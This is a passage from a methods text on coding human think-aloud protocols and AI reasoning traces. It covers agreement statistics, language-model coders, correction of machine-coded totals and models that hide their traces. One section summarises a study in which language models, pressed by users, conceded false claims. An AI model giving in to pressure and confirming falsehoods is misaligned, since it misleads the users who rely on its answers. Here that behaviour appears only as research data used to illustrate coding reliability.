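Before they see the results, researchers should write down the unit, the coding scheme, the rule for deciding that an item was solved as intended, the way of counting, and what will happen to disputed segments. They can use pilot protocols to make these choices. If they choose after seeing the results, it is hard to avoid preferring whichever version gives the clearest result. Two units, two versions of the scheme, three counting rules and two coders already make 24 possible analyses. If these were independent and there were no real difference, there would be a 71% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level. They overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

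In the circulation study, the significance of a result depended on which answers the researchers counted. High explainers improved by 38 percentage points on the test and low explainers by 27, a difference that was not quite significant. The test was open-book, and low explainers looked up many more answers. When the researchers excluded correct answers that students had looked up, the gains were 37 and 15 points, and the difference was significant. The exclusion makes sense because a looked-up answer is weak evidence of what the student understood. It would be more convincing if the researchers had announced it in advance, but they did report both results.

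After running the planned analysis, the researcher should repeat it with other choices that a critic could reasonably have made. For example, Chi and colleagues grouped students by test results instead of by number of explanations and found the same pattern. They also checked their analysis by coding a second time in fine units, though this took 200 hours.

The cheapest check is to run the analysis separately on each coder's original codes. Suppose two coders judge whether students in two classes of 50 used algebra:

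| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | 30 (60%) | 22 (44%) | 16 points |
| Coder 2 | 27 (54%) | 25 (50%) | 4 points |

These coders could disagree about only six of the 100 students, with coder 1 more generous to three in the first class and coder 2 more generous to three in the second. Their agreement would be 94% and kappa 0.88, which is high by any of the usual standards, yet one coder would find a difference between the classes four times as large as the other would. The developer should report both differences and have the six disputed protocols reviewed by someone who does not know which class the students came from.

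Alternative analyses have to answer the same question as the original. The number of problems on which physics students used an example and the number of lines they reread measure different things, so finding no difference in the first does not cast doubt on a claim about how students reread. The two standards for the circulation model are closer to a real test. If the claim is that prompting helps students understand that blood makes two loops, the looser standard is at least as suitable as the strict one, and the researcher would have to report that the difference nearly vanishes under it. If the claim is that prompting helps them learn the detailed structure of the heart, the strict standard is the relevant one.

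## Coding human protocols with software and language models

Several of the checks in the last section involve coding the same protocols again, and few researchers can spare the 200 hours that Chi and colleagues spent on their second coding. Software could make recoding quick, if its codes are accurate enough.

### Rules written by hand

*Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) described PAS-I, a program that analysed protocols of people solving cryptarithmetic puzzles. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a digit, and solvers know from the start that D is 5. PAS-I searched each segment for keywords, turned them into statements such as "R equals 7", and built a graph of what the solver knew at each point.

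If a solver mentioned that R was 7 without explaining why, the program worked backwards. The right-hand column is 5 + 5, which carries 1, so if the solver had assumed that L was 3, the next column would give 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The program then added these steps to the graph. But the steps came from the model of the task, not from the solver's words, so they could not count as evidence for that model.

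Waterman and Newell hoped that fixed rules would be faster and more objective than a human coder. However, they had to write the rules for this one kind of puzzle, and they list fragmented remarks that no keyword rule seemed likely to handle. A person also had to divide the transcript into segments first. Their next program, introduced in *PAS-II* (Waterman and Newell, 1973), was not tied to one task, but it needed a person to work alongside it, and their example was another short cryptarithmetic protocol. Human coders could handle ordinary speech and new tasks much more easily, so most researchers kept coding by hand.

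### The Game of 24

Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, tried again to automate coding, this time with language models. In the Game of 24, players add, subtract, multiply or divide four given numbers to make 24. The researchers had 640 people think aloud while working on ten problems each, with up to three minutes per problem. Another 60 people played without being told to think aloud.

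A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings. The researchers dropped trials in which the person said nothing relevant, along with a few others, leaving 4,947 of the 6,400 trials, from 541 people. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who calculate in silence.

A language model turned each trial into a search graph, similar to a path through the problem space of the Tower of Hanoi. Each point in the graph is a state, defined by the numbers still available, and the lines between points are operations. Separate lines running back from the target, 24, show subgoals such as "Can I make 12?" The model received the transcript, the person's submitted answer and ten worked examples, and wrote a short program that drew the graph. Software checked each graph for impossible steps and sent faulty graphs back to the model up to five times.

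Two of the researchers also coded 50 randomly chosen trials by hand. To compare two coders' graphs, they used graph edit distance, which is the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns one graph into the other. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a solver says, "two plus four is six, no, four times three is twelve, times two is twenty-four, times one." Coder A records everything, but coder B leaves out the abandoned attempt:

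- Coder A: {1, 2, 3, 4} → {1, 3, 6}, and {1, 2, 3, 4} → {1, 2, 12} → {1, 24} → {24}
- Coder B: {1, 2, 3, 4} → {1, 2, 12} → {1, 24} → {24}

Adding one state and one operation to B's graph makes it identical to A's, so the distance is 2. To adjust for graph size, the researchers divided the distance by the larger of the two state counts plus the larger of the two operation counts. This gives 2/(5 + 4) = 0.22. Identical graphs would score 0.

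Unlike kappa, this measure doesn't correct for agreement that takes the coders no effort. Anyone who saw the submitted answer, 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, could draw B's whole graph without reading the transcript. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the models' graphs capture the path to 24 even when they differ a lot from the human coders' graphs, but the submitted answer may explain this, since it shows that path and only the transcript contains the abandoned attempts.

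All seven language models agreed with the two humans significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, although the best three came fairly close. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the main analysis because its graphs contained the fewest errors. Coding 50 trials by hand took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes, so coding all 4,947 would have taken about 816 hours. Claude coded them in under two hours for $74, or about 1.5 cents per trial. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

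Some findings hardly depend on the graphs. People who thought aloud took longer than those who didn't (125 versus 118 seconds) and solved slightly fewer problems (49% versus 53%, p = 0.067), but both groups found the same problems hard. This fits Ericsson and Simon's prediction that putting thoughts into words may slow people down without changing how they think.

Other findings depend much more on the graphs. People solved 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the rest. The graphs show no attempt at division for 47% of those who failed, though they may have considered it silently. People who set one subgoal solved the problem more often than those who set none (65% compared with 53%), but this pattern was weaker or not significant when the researchers used graphs from the next two best models. Only 9% of trials contained a subgoal, so the 50 hand-coded trials probably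 included four or five with one, which is too few to show which model recognised subgoals correctly.

The scheme also had no code for remarks such as "There has to be some multiplication here." If the prompt doesn't let the model leave such a segment uncoded, the model may assign it the nearest code.

Some researchers still code think-aloud data by hand. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), two people reached kappas of 0.77 to 1.00 on 162 utterances and then divided the remaining utterances between them. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) gave language models a larger role in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, using them to generate a cognitive model of how each participant made risky decisions. Adding the think-aloud transcripts to the record of choices improved predictions on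 new data and changed the type of model for 69.4% of participants. The accuracy of these predictions is a useful check because it does not depend on agreement between coders.

### Testing a machine coder

Researchers often compare a machine's codes with one person's, but if the two disagree, either could be wrong. Running a model twice does not help much, because a model that misapplies a code will probably misapply it again. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), two runs of the same model agreed with kappas of 0.87 to nearly 1, higher than the agreement between the human coders.

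Researchers should also test each code separately. In *What do you say?* (2025), a study of classroom interviews, GPT-4o did not reach a kappa of 0.7 with human coders on four codes, including "follow-up" and "redirect", so a person coded those. In *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026), GPT-5 agreed well with people on one coding scheme but too poorly to be useful on another. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared three more recent models with a human coder on 11 user sessions. The models' counts of frustration correlated with the person's at 0.82, but they over-counted most categories. They also under-counted hesitation, so a developer using them to find where students get stuck would miss some moments like "so x is, um".

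Comparisons between a language model and human coders should use the codes the humans assigned before reconciling their disagreements. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4.1 with scores that two experts had settled by discussion for 60 interviews with mathematics teachers. Kappa ranged from 0.36 to 0.61, depending on the prompt. Without the experts' original scores, we can't tell whether a single expert would have done better than 0.61.

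Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that makes this comparison directly. At least three people code the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the machine matches the remaining people as well as the left-out person does. Suppose three people and a machine have coded 100 segments:

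1. Leave out coder 1. For each segment, count how many of the other two chose the machine's code and how many chose coder 1's.
2. Suppose the machine matches them better on 18 segments, coder 1 does on 12, and the two tie on 70. The machine is at least as good as coder 1 on 88% of segments, and coder 1 is at least as good as the machine on 82%.
3. Subtract an allowance from coder 1's figure, because human coding costs more. With an allowance of 10 points, the machine leads by 88 − 72 = 16 points. The standard error is about 5.5 points, so this lead is significant.
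4. Do the same for coders 2 and 3, correcting for the number of tests. The machine passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Without the allowance, the machine would lead coder 1 by only 6 points, which is not significant. Researchers should therefore choose the allowance before they see the codes. As with kappa, the standard error is too small if the segments come from only a few students.

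In many projects, different people code different transcripts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the test for this situation in *AltRA-Test*, although each item still needs codes from at least three people. Their procedure repeatedly replaces one human code per item with the machine's and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. They tried 18 language models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% with the best prompt for each. The procedure often needed only about 100 items.

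### When the human coders disagree

Both tests are easier to pass when the human coders agree poorly. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) had 60 language models respond to users who pressed them to do things like confirm a false claim. The coders recorded whether and how each model gave in or held out, for example by warning the user. The transcripts came from AI systems, but the same problem can arise with human protocols.

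Parikh and two student assistants separately coded how the models responded in 50 transcripts. Their alpha was 0.46, while the alpha among six language models coding the same transcripts was 0.66. Parikh then accepted 113 disputed codes and rejected 73 across the work of all three human coders, and the human alpha rose to 0.79.

Parikh acknowledges that this increase largely reflects the consistency of one person's rulings. At least three of the machines had proposed 112 of the 113 accepted codes, so Parikh's later agreement with the machine majority (0.83) is partly circular. Some evidence suggests that the rulings also made the codes more accurate. One student, who never saw the machines' work, coded after Parikh had revised his own codes. For warnings, the student's kappa was 0.26 with Parikh's original codes and 0.80 with his revised codes.

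Four of the six machines passed the left-out-human test against the original human codes, but none passed on its own against the codes revised after the rulings. The machines' codes had not changed, but the rulings had made the three people's codes more alike, so each left-out person became harder to beat. The first result is the fairer comparison with independent coders, though matching a typical coder is not much of an achievement when alpha is 0.46.

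The kappas between each person and the machine majority also varied greatly from code to code:

| What the model did | Parikh | Student 1 | Student 2 | Parikh after rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in and conceded the point | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Held out and warned the user | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Held out and cited its own rules or nature | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Held out and explained | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

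A researcher could safely use machine codes for concessions, but not for explanations. The code for warnings is harder to judge because, before the rulings, its kappa is high for only one of the three people. Parikh also asked three other language models to predict which codes two readers would agree on. Their predictions correlated weakly with the human coders' agreement (0.28, not significant), so people still have to code the same material to find the codes with low agreement.

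### Correcting totals with a hand-coded sample

A machine that passes these tests will still make mistakes, which can bias the totals. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a study with machine labels that were 90% accurate. Only 40% of the study's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

Their solution, design-based supervised learning, combines machine codes for all the material with human codes for a random sample. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a closely related method called prediction-powered inference. In the simplest case, both come down to:

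corrected share = machine's share in all protocols + average of (human code − machine code) in the sample

Each code is 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if it is not. Suppose a machine codes 5,000 protocols of the equation item and reports that 1,500 students (30%) tried the answer options. People then code a random 200 of these protocols:

| | Human: tried options | Human: did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
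| Machine: tried options | 44 | 20 | 64 |
| Machine: did not | 4 | 132 | 136 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

The machine wrongly included 20 students and missed 4, so the average difference is (4 − 20)/200, or −8 percentage points. The corrected share is 30 − 8 = 22%. The three possible estimates have quite different confidence intervals:

| Estimate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine codes only | 30% | 29% to 31% |
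| Hand-coded sample only | 24% | 18% to 30% |
| Both combined | 22% | 17% to 27% |

The machine-only interval is misleadingly narrow because it leaves out the coding errors. The combined estimate is about as precise as an estimate from 300 hand-coded protocols would have been. A more accurate machine would save more hand-coding, but even a poor one would not bias the combined estimate.

This correction requires the researcher to know each protocol's chance of being in the hand-coded sample, but not the hit and false-alarm rates that the other formula uses. In the example the chance is 4%, so each hand-coded protocol represents 25. For a rare code, the researcher could hand-code half of the protocols that the machine marked and 5% of the others, and weight the two groups by 2 and 20. The full version of design-based supervised learning also uses other information, such as the student's class,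 to predict the human code before correcting the remaining errors. Researchers can then compare classes even if the machine makes more mistakes in one of them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for both methods, including ppi_py for Python and dsl for R.

The correction is less precise when the hand-coded sample is small. Wurgaft and colleagues could have applied it, because they chose their 50 hand-coded trials at random, but each trial that Claude miscoded would have moved the estimate by two percentage points. That is too imprecise to be much use for subgoals, which appeared in 9% of trials.

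The correction also assumes that the human codes are right. If coders systematically mistake checking an answer for trying the options, the corrected total will include their mistake. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a second step in which an expert rules on a random part of the hand-coded sample. The rulings correct the human codes, which then correct the machine's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the cases the expert had ruled on. The expert has to review some cases the coders agreed on, because the coders may have made the same mistake.

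These methods correct totals but not individual codes. In the example, they imply that about 500 of the 1,500 students the machine identified as trying the options did not, and that it missed about 100 who did, but they do not show which students were miscoded.

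## Coding the reasoning traces of AI models

A reasoning trace is already written down, so researchers do not have to record and transcribe it as they would a think-aloud protocol. However, its length can make it difficult to code. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, can write thousands of words about a single item. The equation protocol had eight segments, while DeepSeek-R1's solutions to questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, averaged about 80 sentences. Researchers therefore tend to code a few dozen traces by hand and have another language model code the rest.

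### Sentences, paragraphs, spans and graphs

The simplest unit is the sentence, because the model supplies the punctuation and no typist has to guess where a sentence ends. Li and colleagues, who adapted Schoenfeld's categories for this purpose, coded 3,087 sentences from 38 of the SAT solutions, two for each of 19 mathematical skills. They found that one label per sentence was not enough. A model may spend several paragraphs checking an answer, during which it plans the check, calculates and judges the result. A coder with only one label for a sentence that plans the check must choose between Plan and Verify, so the code can't record both that the sentence is a plan and that it belongs to a check.

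They solved this "planning while verifying" problem with a second layer of codes. Each of the 915 paragraphs also got a label: General for work on the solution itself, Explore for a detour to investigate possibilities, or Verify. Coders labelled all the paragraphs of a solution before they started on its sentences. An invented trace for the equation item shows what this adds:

> Maybe I can just try the options. If x is 4, then 3x + 5 is 17. That's too small.

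The sentence labels would be Explore, Implement and Verify, and the paragraph label would be Explore. Without the paragraph label, the middle sentence looks like a step in a planned solution.

A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), dropped the paragraph labels so that it could compare many models using one uniform unit. Under the coding guide for its framework, ThinkARM, only a sentence like "Maybe we can try..." still counts as Explore, and the calculations after it belong to other categories. ThinkARM's figures for Explore therefore include announcements of exploration but leave out most of the exploring. A developer who wanted to know how much of a trace consisted of trying options would need the paragraph labels.

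Other researchers let the units vary in length. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) divides traces into non-overlapping spans, each with one operation such as recall, deduction or arithmetic. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) allows spans to overlap, so the same words can carry several codes. Its scheme has 28 "cognitive elements" from research on human thinking. Some are steps, such as backtracking or checking a result. Others, such as logical coherence, are properties of a whole line of argument, so a coder cannot recognise them from one segment. For each element, the coder marks the spans that show it and rates the trace 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present).

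*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides traces the most finely. It starts from sentences but splits any sentence whose clauses do different jobs. "So x is 5, but I should check that" would become a Reasoning step and a Planning step. Coders then link earlier steps to later ones and label each link with one of 14 relations. For example, "infer" connects a premise to its result, "verify" connects a claim to the plan to check it, and "backtrack" connects an abandoned plan to its replacement.

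The links record which earlier steps a step used, which a sequence of codes does not. The solver who reached 3x = 15 and then ran through the times table was hard to classify because the codes did not show whether the trials used the result of the subtraction. In a graph, a link from "3x = 15" to "three fives, yes" would show that they did. But coding links can require many more decisions, since a trace with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs of steps that a coder could connect.

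### Agreement between people and agreement with a machine

The five studies differ in whether they measured agreement between people, agreement between people and a machine, or neither:

| Study | Unit | Codes | Agreement between people | Agreement between machine and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Sentence and paragraph | 7 and 3 | None in the main text | Kappa 0.76 (GPT-4.1, sentences) |
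| Li, Fan and colleagues (ThinkARM) | Sentence | 8 | None in the main text | Kappa 0.83 (GPT-5) |
| Li, Kargupta and colleagues | Overlapping span | 28 | None in the main text | None in the main text |
| Lee and colleagues | Step and link | 8 and 14 | Alpha 0.89 for steps, 0.92 for links | Alpha 0.82 for steps, 0.68 for links |
| Jeong and colleagues | Span | 8 | Fleiss' kappa 0.67 | Kappa 0.72 (GPT-5) |

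Li and colleagues trained three coders to a level of reliability that the main text does not give. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the machine's kappa of 0.76 is close to what two people would reach.

The figure of 0.76 may also be too high. It comes from a test set of 30% of the sentences, on which GPT-4.1 matched the human label 80.5% of the time. On all the sentences, with what appears to be the same prompt, it matched only 68.1%. This implies a match of about 63% on the other sentences, and the article does not explain the difference. The comparison of prompts is more informative, because it suggests that a model needs written definitions as much as a human coder does. GPT-4.1 matched 59.5% of the sentence labels with a bare instruction, 60.4% with some coded examples and 67.6% with the full coding guide. For paragraphs, the guide raised the match from 44.4% to 74.0%.

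Lee and colleagues report the highest agreement between people, an alpha of 0.92. Four of the authors coded 31 traces, with two coders per trace working independently until they had finished. Most pairs of steps have no link, which would inflate percentage agreement but not alpha. If the hand-coded graphs had about 1.6 links per step, like the machine-coded ones, only about 2% of the 122,630 pairs would have a link, and an alpha of 0.92 would correspond to roughly 99.6% agreement. The alpha means that when one coder drew a link, the other usually drew the same one.

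The figures have other limits. All four coders had helped to create the scheme, so an outsider with only the written guide might agree less. One of them had already divided the traces into steps, so neither alpha measures agreement on the boundaries. When a machine divided the traces, nearly all its differences from the human version were sentences that one had split and the other had not, and the machine split more in 64% of these. Lee and colleagues judge that the graphs keep the same overall shape, which is plausible, but machine division would still raise the count of steps.

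The machine was much worse than people at drawing links, with an alpha of 0.68. In a later check, one person corrected the machine's work on 30 traces. The machine's links were scored with F1, which combines the share of human links the machine found with the share of its own links that were right. F1 was 0.87 against the corrected traces and 0.65 against traces that people had coded from scratch. The two sets contain different traces, but the most likely reason for the higher score is that a person who sees a plausible link tends to leave it in. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that coding from scratch would probably give a lower score.

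Missing links matter for one of their main results. They found that only 14.4% of the wrong steps in reasoning models' traces led to a wrong final answer, while 79.6% had no connection to the final answer. A step counts as connected only if the machine found every link in some chain from the step to the answer. If it finds each link 87% of the time, it will find all of a five-link chain only about half the time. Some errors that look unused may therefore have contributed to the answer. Links that the machine added wrongly would have the opposite effect, and we cannot tell from F1 which effect is larger.

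Lee and colleagues also repeated one analysis with a different machine coder. They compared steps that DeepSeek-R1 had commented on approvingly ("that makes sense") with steps it had commented on negatively. With Google's Gemini 3 models as coders, 78% of the first group and 49% of the second were correct. With GPT-5.1, the figures were 79% and 63%. As they point out, the direction stays the same. However, the difference falls from 29 points to 15, so how strongly approval predicts correctness depends on the coder.

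Jeong and colleagues had seven people, three of them authors, check GPT-5's labels on 84 spans. Three people labelled each span. All three agreed on 50 spans and two of the three on another 31, so any two people agreed about 72% of the time. GPT-5 matched the majority on 64 spans, or 76%. A majority of three is more reliable than any one of its members and so is easier for a good coder to match, which means the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-5 is better than a person. A fair comparison would leave out one person at a time and compare both that person and GPT-5 with the others, as in the test by Calderon and colleagues.

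The check also covers only part of the coding. GPT-5 chose where each span began and ended, and the people did not mark boundaries. The sample contained up to 12 spans per label, although in one model's traces arithmetic was almost 12 times as common as breaking a problem into parts, so agreement on all the spans could be higher or lower than in the sample. The eight labels in the check account for about three quarters of the spans in that model's traces. The rest include detecting errors and validating a strategy, kinds of steps that coders in the other studies often confused with something else.

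Li, Kargupta and colleagues coded the largest collection but give the least evidence of how reliable the coding is. They used GPT-4.1 to code 192,212 traces from 18 sources and 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud, with instructions developed on a pilot set of human transcripts. They report an agreement of 0.59 between two people and GPT-4.1 on a separate task, coding research papers.

This makes the comparison between people and models less certain. On 30 shared problems, 25 of the 28 elements appeared more often in the models' traces after an adjustment for length. Li, Kargupta and colleagues acknowledge that people thinking aloud leave practised steps unsaid. A machine coder may also miss more elements in halting, unpunctuated transcripts of speech than in tidy prose, which could produce part of the difference. Hand-coding a sample from both groups would show whether this happened.

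The adjustment for length is also mild, since it divides by the logarithm of the length. In one printed example, a model wrote 744 words and a person said 285. The model's trace is 2.6 times as long, but its divisor is only about 17% larger if length is counted in words. A longer trace has more chances to show an element, and the adjustment leaves most of that advantage in place. The two exceptions, awareness of one's circumstances and of one's own limits, are more convincing because people showed them more often despite the models' advantage in length.

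### What ThinkARM found in 410,991 sentences

Li, Fan and colleagues had 15 models solve 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. The 1,500 responses contained 410,991 sentences. The coding scheme combines Schoenfeld's six categories with Monitor and a new category, Answer, for sentences that state an answer to the problem. People coded all the responses to nine of the problems, and the researchers compared these codes with those from four language models. GPT-5 agreed most closely with the human codes, and the researchers used it to code all the responses.

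GPT-5 received the coding guide, the problem, the preceding text and the labels it had already assigned, and had to justify each new label. The context probably helps with sentences that make no sense alone. However, this procedure is the opposite of shuffling the segments, and earlier labels could influence later ones. That matters here because several of ThinkARM's findings are about which code follows which.

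The researchers divided each trace into 25 equal parts and plotted where each category occurred. Read, Analyze, Plan and Explore were most common early, Implement peaked in the middle, and Verify increased towards the end. Monitor was common at the beginning and end. They call this pattern a "cognitive heartbeat". Because they scaled each category separately, the curves show when a category tends to occur but not how common it is.

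They calculated the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each category. In the seven reasoning models whose traces they could read, Implement took up 34% to 38% of the text, Explore 9% to 14%, and Verify 9% to 12%. In five models that answered without a trace, Implement took up 41% to 66%, Explore less than 3%, and Verify 3% to 5%. Reasoning models often alternated between exploring and monitoring or checking, while the other models mostly moved straight towards implementation.

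Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had profiles close to its own, even at a tiny fraction of its size. Finding that many models reason alike is therefore less impressive when several of them derive from DeepSeek-R1. Four of ThinkARM's seven open reasoning models are DeepSeek-R1 or models trained on its output, and so are seven of the 16 text models in the study by Li, Kargupta and colleagues. That study found that the 28 elements ranked in almost the same order across models, but those seven models are closer to one observation than to seven independent ones.

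The profiles also changed with the difficulty of the problems. Verify made up 11% of Qwen-3-32B's text in reasoning mode on the olympiad problems, but 56% on 50 grade-school word problems. DeepSeek-R1's share fell slightly, from 10% to 8%, and two models that answered without a trace hardly checked the grade-school problems at all. A model's profile on hard problems therefore does not predict how much it will check on easy ones.

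The researchers next looked for patterns that go with correct answers. They fitted a regression to 500 traces from five reasoning models, using more than 70 features, including the share of each category and the number of transitions from each category to each other one. A large share of Explore was the strongest sign of a wrong answer (a coefficient of −0.54). Moving from Explore to Monitor was the strongest sign of a right answer (+0.41), while moving from Explore to Verify (−0.45) or straight to Answer (−0.41) went with wrong answers. They interpret this to mean that in successful solutions, the model pauses to assess its progress after exploring.

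Problem difficulty is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. A hard problem makes a model explore more and also makes it more likely to fail, so exploring could be correlated with failure without causing it. The article presents the regression as a diagnostic case study and reports no accuracy for traces outside the fitted sample. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem would be a better test.

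The researchers also compared three methods for shortening a model's traces, using the smallest DeepSeek-R1 copy. L1 cut the text by 75% and checking by 85%, and removed most of the loops in which the model analysed, checked and analysed again. A method by Arora and Zanette cut the text by 46% and checking by 53%, and kept more of the original pattern. Two shortened models can therefore differ in how much they still check, and measuring only their accuracy and length would miss this difference.

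### What the confusion tables show

Li, Fan and colleagues print a table for each machine coder that cross-tabulates its labels with the human labels. They report that the tables cover 7,067 sentences, but the cells of each table add up to 7,799. Most likely, 7,067 counts only the sentences from reasoning models, because the accuracies they report separately for reasoning and other models fit the tables almost exactly if the remaining 732 sentences came from the other models.

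GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 look interchangeable on the overall figures. GPT-5 matched the human label on 6,733 sentences and GPT-4.1 on 6,715, a difference of 18, and their kappas are 0.829 and 0.827. Their totals for each code are far apart:

| Code | Human total | GPT-5 total | GPT-4.1 total | Human labels GPT-5 matched | Human labels GPT-4.1 matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 289 | 295 | 329 | 90% | 95% |
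| Analyze | 1,407 | 1,115 | 1,561 | 73% | 87% |
| Plan | 774 | 637 | 890 | 75% | 88% |
| Implement | 2,666 | 2,976 | 2,670 | 95% | 92% |
| Explore | 654 | 677 | 562 | 91% | 79% |
| Verify | 1,148 | 1,249 | 855 | 87% | 68% |
| Monitor | 445 | 392 | 521 | 72% | 92% |
| Answer | 416 | 458 | 411 | 97% | 94% |

People labelled 14.7% of the sentences Verify, while GPT-5 labelled 16.0% and GPT-4.1 labelled 11.0%. Choosing between the two models by kappa would mean relying on a difference of 18 sentences out of 7,799, yet GPT-5's Verify figure is about 45% higher than GPT-4.1's. The two Gemini models that the researchers tried had lower kappas and labelled even more of the sentences Verify, at 16.6% and 18.1%.

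Coders could easily differ on these sentences. Suppose a trace reads, "Let me double-check. 3 times 5 plus 5 is 20." The second sentence is a calculation, which suggests Implement, but it is also part of a check. GPT-5 chose Implement for 89 sentences that people had labelled Verify, and Verify for 86 that people had labelled Implement, so these errors nearly cancel in the label totals. GPT-4.1's errors do not cancel, because it gave other labels to 366 sentences that people had labelled Verify, including 151 it labelled Analyze, and chose Verify for only 73 that people had labelled something else.

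GPT-5's most common error was to label Analyze sentences as Implement. It did this 225 times, which is about 3% of all sentences but 16% of the Analyze sentences. As a result, GPT-5 undercounted Analyze sentences by 21% and overcounted Implement sentences by 12%. Li, Fan and colleagues nevertheless argue that GPT-5's errors are small enough to ignore.

GPT-5's coding errors matter more for some findings than for others. They are too small to explain the difference in Explore between reasoning models and the others, because that difference is large and GPT-5's total for Explore was within 4% of the human total. But they could easily explain small differences in Implement, such as the three-point difference between GPT-4o, where Implement takes up 41% of the text, and Phi-4-Reasoning, a reasoning model, where it takes up 38%.

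The regression uses pairs of codes, so an error in either code affects it. GPT-5 matched the human code for 91% of Explore sentences and 72% of Monitor sentences. If the errors were independent, it would correctly record only about 66% of the moves from Explore to Monitor. It also labelled 53 of the 445 Monitor sentences Verify. Some moves that people would have coded as Explore to Monitor must therefore appear as Explore to Verify. The first kind of move was associated with right answers and the second with wrong ones. If such errors are equally common in right and wrong solutions, they weaken the measured contrast, and the real one is stronger. The article has no separate tables for right and wrong solutions, so the equal error rates remain an assumption.

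Using a model's coding bias in one study to correct its codes in another is risky, because the bias can change. In the earlier study by Li and colleagues, people labelled 20.3% of the test sentences Verify, while GPT-4.1 labelled 28.4%, or 40% more. In ThinkARM, the same model used the label 26% less often than people did. Its most common error also reversed, from labelling analysis as checking to labelling checking as analysis.

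The correction formula for hit and false-alarm rates shows how badly the old bias would fit the new data. In the earlier study, GPT-4.1 found 91% of the Verify sentences and wrongly added 12.5% of the others. Applied to its ThinkARM share of 11.0%, these rates give

(0.110 − 0.125) / (0.91 − 0.125) = −0.02

or minus 2% checking, when people found 14.7%. The problems, the models that wrote the traces, the coding guide and the prompt had all changed between the studies, so nobody can tell which of them reversed the bias. A machine coder therefore needs a new hand-coded sample whenever one of these changes, even if its kappa was high the last time.

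### Models that hide their traces

Some companies do not let users read their models' traces. ThinkARM includes three such models, o1-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI and Gemini-2.5-Flash from Google, and GPT-5 could code only their final responses. The table compares them with models whose full output was available:

| Model | Text available | Explore | Verify | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
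| DeepSeek-R1 | Trace and answer | 9.2% | 10.2% | 9,250 |
| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning mode | Trace and answer | 11.6% | 10.5% | 12,931 |
| Qwen-3-32B, ordinary mode | Answer (no trace) | 1.0% | 3.4% | 2,649 |
| GPT-4o | Answer (no trace) | 2.6% | 4.8% | 690 |
| o1-mini | Answer (trace hidden) | 0.7% | 4.3% | 563 |
| o3-mini | Answer (trace hidden) | 1.0% | 4.7% | 1,027 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Answer (trace hidden) | 0.4% | 6.8% | 2,290 |

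By these figures, the three closed models explore as little as models that do not reason before answering, but the figures cover only the text the companies made visible. Li, Fan and colleagues compared traces with final answers from open reasoning models and found that loops of exploring, monitoring and checking were typical of the traces, while the answers were mostly linear. A closed model could therefore explore at length in its hidden trace and still produce the response in the table.

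Having only the final answers of closed models is a sampling problem that collecting more answers will not solve. A final answer is a separate text written for a reader after the work is done, so it is not a random sample of the trace. Coding a million answers would give a very precise estimate of the features of answers, but not of traces. To compare open and closed models fairly, a researcher would have to ignore the open models' traces and compare only answers, which would show little about how any of the models solved the problem.

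Researchers can also try to generalise from open models. Lee and colleagues expect other reasoning models to resemble the three they studied, because two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had almost the same mixture of steps and links despite their different base models. This is some evidence, but three open models are a small basis for a claim about models whose training is also secret.

For a benchmark developer, the safest code for a hidden trace is "cannot tell". Suppose a closed model answers the equation item with "Subtract 5 to get 3x = 15, then divide by 3 to get x = 5." The codes would be Subtract, Divide and Answer, and the solution would count as algebra under any of the decision rules for that item. But the model may have tried all four options in the hidden trace and written out the algebra afterwards. If 40 of 100 solutions come from closed models and are coded "cannot tell",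 and 45 of the other 60 show algebra, the share solved by algebra is between 45% and 85%.

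## Whether coded reasoning traces show how a model solved a benchmark item

With an open model, the developer can at least read the trace. Suppose one answers the equation item as follows (the trace is invented):

> Subtract 5 from both sides, so 3x = 15. Divide by 3, so x = 5. Let me check: 3 times 5 plus 5 is 20. The answer is 5.

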